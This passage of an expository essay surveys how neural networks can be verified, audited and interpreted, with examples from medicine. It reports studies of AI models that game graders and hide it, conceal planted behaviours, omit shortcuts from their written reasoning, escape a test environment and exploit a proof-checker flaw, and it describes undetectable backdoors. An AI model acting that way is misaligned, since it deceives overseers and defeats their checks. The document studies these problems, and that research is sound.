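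### Restricting the inputs

Proofs can cover every combination of values a network will receive if it has few inputs and their ranges are known. One of the competition's oldest benchmarks concerns ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Another benchmark covers control tasks with two to six inputs and requires a proof for every state within fixed limits.

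An engineer with such a proof can put a few lines of ordinary code in front of the network that reject any input outside the limits or pass it to a simpler system. For example, the toy alarm could reject readings below 25 °C or above 45 °C, which probably come from a faulty thermometer. The proof then has to cover only the readings that get through.

Certification also depends on the network staying the same. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, considers only models that finish learning before they enter service. An assessor can then be sure that the network she examined is the one in use.

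Limiting each input separately is of little use for a CT scan. If a system has five inputs and each is divided into ten ranges, a verifier can check all 100,000 regions one at a time. A CT slice has 262,144 pixels, and dividing each into just dark and light gives about 10^78,900 regions, which is too many to check that way. A rule that every pixel must lie on the grey scale would also admit any picture, not only head scans. To admit only proper head scans, the hospital would need a program that recognises them, and that would probably be another neural network.

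The two sentence classifiers in the table show how far this approach currently goes with language. One recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. Their designers used a language model to turn each sentence, and rewordings with the same meaning, into points described by 30 numbers. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the required answer everywhere in the smallest box containing the points for a sentence and its rewordings. The designers suggest using such classifiers to screen what reaches a larger system. But the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

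A hospital could go further and replace free text with a form that has a few fixed fields. It would then have far fewer inputs to verify, but the physician could no longer ask the question she had in mind.

### Properties that nobody can state formally

A verifier can prove that a network's answer is stable without proving that it is right. A haemorrhage model might give the same wrong reading for every scan close to the one on the physician's screen, and a proof of stability would still be valid. Proving that the model never misses a bleed would require a definition of a bleed in terms of pixels, which is missing. Delseny and colleagues list specifying what a learned component should do as one of their seven main challenges, separately from verifying it.

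The same obstacle rules out a proof that a language model gives helpful and true answers. The verifier would need a formula that specifies the acceptable answers to every possible question. It would have to describe the relevant facts about the world and what the person asking needs. Nobody has written such a formula, and faster computers would not help, because the verifier would still have no statement to prove.

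Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant faults in certain networks that no efficient inspection will find. Users therefore can't rely on inspecting the network when the vendor may be dishonest.

### Checking the output instead of the system

If the system supplies a proof along with its answer, users can avoid these difficulties by checking the proof and ignoring how the system found it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes this case for programs written by AI. He argues that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense while searching for a proof, because a proof checker will reject any invalid step and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that is far easier to examine than the model.

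Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced a complete proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. A mathematician can trust the result without reading all of them, but needs to trust Lean's checker and confirm that the short statement at the end is Fermat's theorem.

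The same approach works for software, even when the number of possible inputs is enormous. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that had previously required years of expert effort. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work started from fuzz testing, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. That is more than 10^150,000,000 inputs, far more than the number of possible prompts for any current language model.

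A hospital could use this method for the dosing program described earlier by having a language model write the program together with a proof that the dose is right for every weight from 2 to 200 kilograms. The model would still be opaque, but the hospital would no longer depend on it.

The physician cannot get a similar proof that her patient's brain is bleeding. Kang and Kim argue that no proof checker can establish whether an answer learned from data is correct, because correctness depends on facts about the world, not on mathematical definitions.

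### Whether the proved statement is the one that matters

A proof checker cannot determine whether users have chosen the right property to prove. The proofs about the 123 libraries show that the test programs will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, but an image library could pass and still return the wrong picture.

Statistics about verified programs can mislead for the same reason. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for getting a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny lets programmers add a postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result. On a set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. The verifier had confirmed, for example, that these programs would finish, but not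 that they would return the right answer. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification of the task. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results more than the method, whose example prompt contained no postcondition.

A postcondition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should find the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7. In their system, every verified program had to refer to a specification, yet 11% of the verified programs in one set of tasks and 15% in another failed tests that the system had not seen. A poor specification is the most obvious explanation, though they caution that a failed test does not identify the cause.

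Users can detect some weak specifications without understanding the proof. They can take an answer they know is wrong, such as 0 for the list above, and check whether the specification accepts it. Vempaty and colleagues recommend an automated version of this check. The check is still a form of testing, so it can reveal only the flaws that the chosen examples expose, but users are now testing a short statement instead of an opaque network.

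Someone also has to read the definitions the statement depends on. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when a team formalised a cryptography paper, the definitions took more human effort than the proofs. The team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them and compare them with the paper. A physician could probably check a dosing rule this way, but for most software she would have to rely on a specialist, perhaps with AI help.

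### Where risk remains after a proof

Kang and Kim name four conditions that a safety proof depends on but cannot establish. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the underlying mathematical theory must be free of contradictions, the definitions must capture what people mean by "safe", and the mathematical model must match the system in use. Users have the least reason to worry about contradictions in the theory. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, but all proofs in the theory share this one assumption, and mathematicians have studied it for a century.

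Kang and Kim report that two 2026 releases of the proof checker Lean fixed four flaws that could have let it accept invalid proofs. AI systems had helped to find the flaws, and an OpenAI agent had used one to produce two working "proofs" of a falsehood. Verifiers for neural networks are more exposed to such errors, because the competition does not require them to produce a proof that another program can check. Its organisers count a claimed proof as correct unless someone finds a counterexample, though they hope eventually to require checkable proofs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the verifier that came fourth, and one for the winner. For the small transformers in the table, a tool called ACT claimed proofs in all 200 cases, while the winner claimed 123. ACT may be better at this task, or some of its claims may be errors that nobody has caught.

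A proof can be valid even when its model of the system is wrong. In the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, one component was supposed only to fetch software packages, but the agents could also make it send requests of its own. Kang and Kim point out that if someone had proved the environment safe by assuming this component only fetched packages, the proof would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

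Verified software has shown the same weakness. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of attacking it with generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors. The two bugs found were outside the part the proofs covered, and one was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

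For neural networks, ordinary rounding creates a gap of this kind. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers model networks using exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers, so an output very close to a limit may fall on the wrong side of it. Faulty equipment can cause larger errors. Suppose the thermometer attached to the toy alarm reads 1.5 degrees too low. A patient at 39.4 °C should produce an output of 4.8 and set off the alarm. Instead, the network receives a reading of 37.9 °C and produces 1.8, so the alarm stays silent, as the nurse's proof guarantees for that reading.

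## What can be learned from inside the network

Dijkstra proposed studying the structure of programs that have too many inputs to test. Anyone with a network's weights can try the same, because they can read every intermediate number the network computes. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from these internal computations. An explanation is most useful as a check when it supports a conclusion about untried inputs, such as whether the haemorrhage model would still work if the hospital changed its scanner.

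### Scores for the parts of an input

The diagnostic model in the physician's hospital highlights suspect regions of a scan. Feature attribution is one way to produce these highlights. It scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a blood test result, for its contribution to the output.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Two more elaborate methods compare the input with a baseline. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the real one, and adds up each feature's effect along the way. SHAP replaces features with values from the training data, in many combinations, and averages the difference that each feature's real value makes. In both methods the scores add up to the gap between this output and the baseline output:

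score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₚ = f(input) − f(baseline)

For SHAP, the last term is the average output over the training data.

The sum looks like a complete account of the output. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such scores can be worthless for predicting what the model would do if a feature changed. A small example shows why. Suppose three toy networks predict a risk of bleeding from one number x, a patient's dose of a blood thinner, where 0 is no dose and 1 is her current dose:

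A(x) = max(0, x)

B(x) = 3 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5)

C(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5)

All three predict 0 for no dose and 1 for the current dose, so with no dose as the baseline, the dose gets a score of 1 in each. If the physician cuts the dose by a tenth, A's prediction falls to 0.9, B's rises to 1.1 and C's stays at 1. She cannot tell from the score which of these will happen.

The theorem extends this to inputs with many features. It covers every method whose scores add up as above and which, when a model is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, scores each feature by its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible network can combine any behaviour near the input with any score, because changing its outputs far away, towards the baseline, moves the score and leaves the nearby behaviour alone. Suppose a user has some rule for reading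 the scores. Let r be the lowest probability with which her rule recognises a model whose output rises with the feature, and s the lowest probability with which it recognises one whose output falls. Then

r + s ≤ 1,

and she could reach 1 by tossing a coin.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and similar local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. People do rely on these scores for such questions. In one study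 of clinical trials, researchers took scores close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that the theorem does not allow without further assumptions.

The gradient distinguishes the three toy networks because it is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. But it is only reliable for small changes. B's gradient implies that stopping the drug would raise the predicted risk, when the prediction would actually fall to 0.

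Bilodeau and colleagues point to a cruder method that is guaranteed to work, which is to change the input and run the model again. For a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would reveal, with a probability above 90% and no false alarms, whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This method is still a form of testing, and it answers one question about one image.

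### Cues that nobody suspects

A physician who suspects that a network relies on the scanner can check for that, but it is harder to discover a faulty cue that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately built such cues into networks. In one task, networks estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other images switched its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background.

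When the tag was in the picture, heat maps from the faulty networks highlighted it, so someone who already suspected the tag could confirm the suspicion. On images without the tag, the heat maps showed no clear sign that anything was wrong, which is unsurprising because a heat map can only highlight what is in the image. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in sound networks that ignored it, and they were poor at revealing reliance on the blur even when the researchers knew to look for it.

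Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend different classifiers of dog breeds. Participants who had not been warned about hidden cues gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. One kind, which listed the training images that had most influenced an answer, also lowered the rating of a sound model to 3. Among participants who had been warned, only those with a tool that measures a model's dependence on a named concept rated the faulty models 2.

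The tool worked for people who could name the right concept, so it helps little when the fault is unknown. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may also be effective for unknown cues.

### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious because it tries to describe the computation itself. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activations using a few "features" from a large set. They label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. A circuit is a group of features or neurons, and the connections between them, that carries out a task.

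*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5, and together they yield 95. The researchers found the last-digit feature active in other tasks too, such as calculating a journal's year of publication from its volume number. A finding like this is evidence about untried inputs, because the model uses the same mechanism for many sums. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

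A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Suppose a haemorrhage model has one group of neurons for the brightness of fresh blood and another for the swelling around it, and either group alone gives the right answer on every test scan. A researcher who deletes everything except the first group will conclude that she has found the mechanism, and so will a colleague who keeps only the second. The two explanations imply different answers for a bleed without swelling. Méloux and colleagues showed this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations.

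### Looking for planted faults

Blind audits are a more practical test, because the auditors do not know what is wrong with the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find what was odd about it. Three succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result does not show how much access to the model's internals helped.

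In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated the model and could then make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which did not look inside the model. That tool had another model write many varied openings of texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

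The benefit of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When the model had learned it from documents describing it, and had received the milder training against confession, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When the model had learned it from sample conversations, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that the agent could fail to use the right evidence even when a tool surfaced it. The agent sometimes neglected the tool or could not separate signal from noise.

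Besides finding a fault, a user needs to predict when it will appear. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no to cases described by ten fields, following a secret rule that used one to four of the fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on whether logging is off and how closely people are watching. An AI predictor saw ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more cases.

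Zhong and colleagues also trained some of the models to give a true explanation of their rule and others to give a confident explanation based on entirely different fields. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the predictor received besides ten cases | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
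| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradient methods helped modestly, and the others did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. Gradient scores were high for the fields that mattered to the decision, whereas scores from most other tools depended mainly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the predictor, and gained only one or two points over relevance patching. The small models and artificial rules should have made the task easier.

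### Faults that arise by themselves

Interpretability tools may look better than they are when tested on faults that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours that language models show without such training. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but it said the range was 2 to 9. The names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to one.

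An AI predictor had to judge, from the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, whether the change would substantially alter the behaviour. It could also consult one of three tools that describe activations in words. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, none of the tools improved its predictions. They changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Two other predictor models gave similar results.

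Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation for why similar tools had succeeded on planted faults. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, the word shows up in its activations although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can notice that it doesn't belong. The cause of a natural mistake, however, is usually already in the prompt. In effect, the tools described the parameter names and the mistaken range without connecting them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one thing caused another for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

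The experiment let the predictor read the activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the test it was supposed to predict. Better tools might also find what these missed, but a user doesn't need them for questions of this kind, since she can rename the parameters herself and ask again. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such experiment exists, such as finding out whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested had changed its behaviour, but in those cases nobody can check the tool.

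### What an internal probe can estimate

A more encouraging mathematical result is that the limits Srivastava derived for testing from the outside do not apply to a tester with a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's activations to classify some hidden state as on or off.

Suppose the haemorrhage model enters such a state whenever it detects signs of brain surgery. The probe notices the state 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of other scans. If a fraction p of a hospital's scans put the model in this state, the probe will flag a fraction

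q = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p,

so the tester can work backwards:

p = (q − 0.05) / 0.75.

If the probe flags 42.5% of the scans at a neurosurgical centre, half of them put the model in the hidden state. The tester can work this out without knowing the correct diagnoses, which are the slowest part of ordinary testing to obtain.

Srivastava calls 0.75 the quality of the probe, γ. It is the sum of the two rates at which the probe is right, 0.80 and 0.95, minus 1, so a probe that guesses has a quality of zero. With m scans, the standard error of the estimate is at most 1/(2γ√m), or about two percentage points for 1,000 scans in this example. A probe with a quality of 0.1 would need 56 times as many scans for the same precision.

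Srivastava also gives a formula for the harder part, how often the model errs while it is in the hidden state, but the formula is wrong. It multiplies the error rate among flagged scans by 0.95, subtracts 0.05 times the error rate among the others, and divides by 0.75. For a model that misread every scan, it gives an error rate of 120%. Srivastava's sample size for estimating the total risk depends on this formula, so only the estimate of how often the state occurs is reliable.

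That estimate requires scans from the place of use. With those, the tester could also have overcome the black-box limit by ordinary testing, if she knew the right diagnoses. The state must also be simply on or off. Most importantly, she must know the probe's error rates at that hospital. If the false alarm rate there is actually 10%, the probe will flag a tenth of the scans even when no patient has had surgery, and the formula will give 6.7% as the share that triggered the state. Measuring how often the probe detects the state also requires scans that are known to trigger it. A hospital can easily find patients who have had brain surgery, but nobody can collect examples of a trigger that nobody suspects.

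### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can read this reasoning without any tools, but it helps them see inside the network only if it mentions what influenced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning. It did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In a second experiment, they trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

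Training can make the text even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally fell on the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts dropped by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only admitted shortcuts would have overstated the improvement. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

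Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is no safer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the circuit they had traced did something else. Karvonen and colleagues found that training could make a model much better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers. But a different model with the same training predicted those effects equally well, so there was no sign that the first had special insight into itself.

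Explanations can still be useful. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, a true explanation helped the predictor more than any internal tool did, and a false one left it slightly worse off than no explanation. Users have trouble telling the two apart because both sound equally confident. A user has good grounds to reject an answer if the explanation includes a shortcut, but if it mentions none, she has learned little and has to check the answer some other way.

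### What reaches the end user

The physician could do very little of this research herself. Gradients, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing all require the model's weights. When the weights are public, as with Gemma, anyone with the hardware and the skill can use these tools. When the model runs on the vendor's computers, only the vendor and any auditors it admits can use them. The auditor in *AuditBench* reached its 35.5% through ordinary chat, which is roughly the access a member of the public has. Even the more successful tools that did not use the model's internals needed control over the raw text that the model continues, which a chat window does not normally offer.

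The physician sees only what the vendor builds into the product, which may be a heat map, a paragraph of reasoning or a summary of an audit. She cannot repeat the analysis behind any of them, so she has to trust the vendor's method as well as its model.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that explanations given to end users may sometimes do more harm than good. They observe that the legal duty to give reasons mainly affects the person who decides. A judge who has to justify a ruling thinks harder about it and worries about how colleagues will receive it. An explanation attached to a machine's output has no such effect on the machine, but it can still add to the machine's authority, as reasons also do in law. That makes a persuasive but false explanation dangerous. Their argument concerns people subject to automated decisions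 more than physicians, who can at least compare a heat map with the scan. Experiments can test whether explanations help people predict a system or catch its mistakes.

Out of similar worries, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that where a good explanation is not feasible, regulators should require evidence that a system's outputs are reliable, both before and after it enters use. They also say this must not become an excuse for opacity where an explanation is feasible. Their proposal brings the user back to statistical testing and its conditions on samples and oracles.

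### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should train models people can read, rather than try to explain black boxes. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace the model.

Her best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. A computer derived these rules from data:

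1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts have used. A defendant or a judge can work out its prediction for any person, including people unlike anyone in the data, without a heat map or access to a vendor's computers. They can also see that it counts youth and being male against a defendant, and object. The rules do not show how often the predictions are right, so the list still needs testing. But a tester can group the inputs as she would for the dosing program, because everyone under the same rule gets the same prediction.

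Rudin calls it a myth that such simplicity reduces accuracy when the data's features already mean something, such as age or the number of prior offences, because careful work on those features often closes the accuracy gap. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel are less optimistic, and write that systems that are both reliable and explainable are often limited to simpler models or low-stakes uses.

Scans are harder, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin points to image classifiers that base their answer on how closely parts of a new picture resemble typical parts of training pictures. A physician could see that the model had matched a bright patch to a known bleed, and disagree. But a neural network would still compute the resemblance, and she could not predict from the matches shown which patches it would match on the next scan. The same limit applies to a model that first detects findings,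 such as swelling or a shifted midline, and then combines them by a simple formula. She could read the formula, but not the networks that detect the findings. For free-form questions about a patient, no readable model is nearly as capable as a large language model.

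## Experiments on predicting how a system will behave

People who cannot understand a network's inner workings may still learn from experience how it behaves. Experimenters can test this by showing people examples of a system's behaviour, with or without explanations, and then asking them to predict what it will do with new inputs. The scores measure how well people generalise from a few cases.

Kandul et al. (2023) argue that people can control a system effectively only if they can predict it well enough, because someone who can foresee an output can detect and prevent a mistake. They add that prediction in this narrow sense does not require an explanation, since a user could rely on the system's past accuracy, although that would not tell her which outputs are wrong.

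### Predicting outputs with and without explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing explanations by whether they help people predict a model's output. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and predict what the model would do if the input changed in a given way.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with a network's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the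 same new cases again.

Both networks were right more than 80% of the time, so a participant could have predicted them well by answering the questions herself. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing cases so that the network was wrong on half of them. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes altered the output. Guessing would therefore score about 50%. Without explanations, participants scored 63% on reviews and 71% on incomes, so they learned something from the examples alone.

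The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for the most influential features) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (conditions that make the output very likely) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a similar typical example) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
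| Decision boundary (small edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the gains of 11.3 and 9.5 points were statistically significant, and each has a margin of error of about nine points. Among 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level, one would be expected to look significant by chance even if no explanation works. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. But the margins are so wide that some of the other explanations may help too.

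One of the failures shows that a user would need an explanation that still applies after the input changes. The network rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and participants had to predict its verdict after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. Anchor's explanation gave the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive verdict, so it didn't help participants predict the verdict once that word was gone.

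Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed why the network produced its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. Physicians' approval of a vendor's heat maps therefore does not establish that the maps help them.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, participants predicted how a detector of fake hotel reviews would classify new reviews, and edited reviews to shift its output.

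### A model simple enough to predict

People can predict a model most easily if they can work out its answer by hand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested whether this also helps people correct the model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only the features and the resulting price. The models gave the same price for nearly every apartment, so they differed almost only in how they were presented.

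In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's formula were the best at guessing what price the model would predict. But for ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, the model priced it at $1.5 million, which was far too much. People who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average. Those who saw either formula gave estimates closer to the mistaken price than those who saw no formula. The second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

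The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. It appeared again in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that a visible formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout.

These results qualify the claim by Kandul et al. Someone who knows the formula can predict the $1.5 million figure but needs to know something about apartments to see that it is wrong. Similarly, a physician might learn that the model highlights every bright patch and still have to decide whether a particular patch is blood.

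### Inferring an ability from one answer

Users of a language model usually need to predict which questions it will get right, not its exact words, and they often judge this from a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule people follow in making this judgement the human generalisation function.

To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question x correctly. They then showed how a model had answered another question, x′, and asked again. If b(x) is the first belief and b(x | x′) the second, the answer to x′ changed the person's belief by

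b(x | x′) − b(x).

They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs, the belief did not change. The changes that did occur were regular enough for a small language model to learn. The model's predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

People's inferences were often sensible but wrong. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a football player held after a series of swaps, which made participants more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question about the same three players, but it got that question wrong. The model also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at adding and multiplying single-digit numbers.

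More recent evidence also suggests that abilities do not carry over between tasks as people expect. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that language models' success varied greatly between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that subject expertise did not explain the variation. A model might therefore use the same patient records to predict readmissions well but infections poorly, so a hospital would have to test each task separately.

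Users' wrong inferences can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. A user notices that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic. She concludes that the second is good at all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she has equal numbers of each kind, the first model gets every problem she gives it right, while the second gets a third wrong.

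Vafa and colleagues compared eight real models and found signs that how well a model matches people's expectations depends on how sure a user must be before relying on it. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a user who demands 99%. However, the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for a much weaker model, and they came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a program that estimated people's beliefs. The scores are firmer evidence that, for all eight models, people gave questions the model would get wrong roughly a 60% chance of a right answer. At the 99% setting, the score is almost entirely the average chance people gave of a wrong answer on those questions.

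In a smaller test on chemistry and logic questions, participants judged answers from both other people and a language model. The more confident they were that a person would get the next question right, the more often that person did. The relationship was less clear for the language model.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A user can also judge each answer as it arrives. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it had assigned to its answer. Participants could not see this probability.

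Suppose we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. With the models' usual explanations, participants rated the right answer higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so their probabilities contained a good deal of information about their mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

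On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This result depends partly on the questions, which Steyvers and colleagues selected to cover a wide range of the models' internal confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so people used to better performance could have had reasonable expectations and still overestimated the models here. Most participants also lacked expertise in the subjects, so a physician might do better with medical questions.

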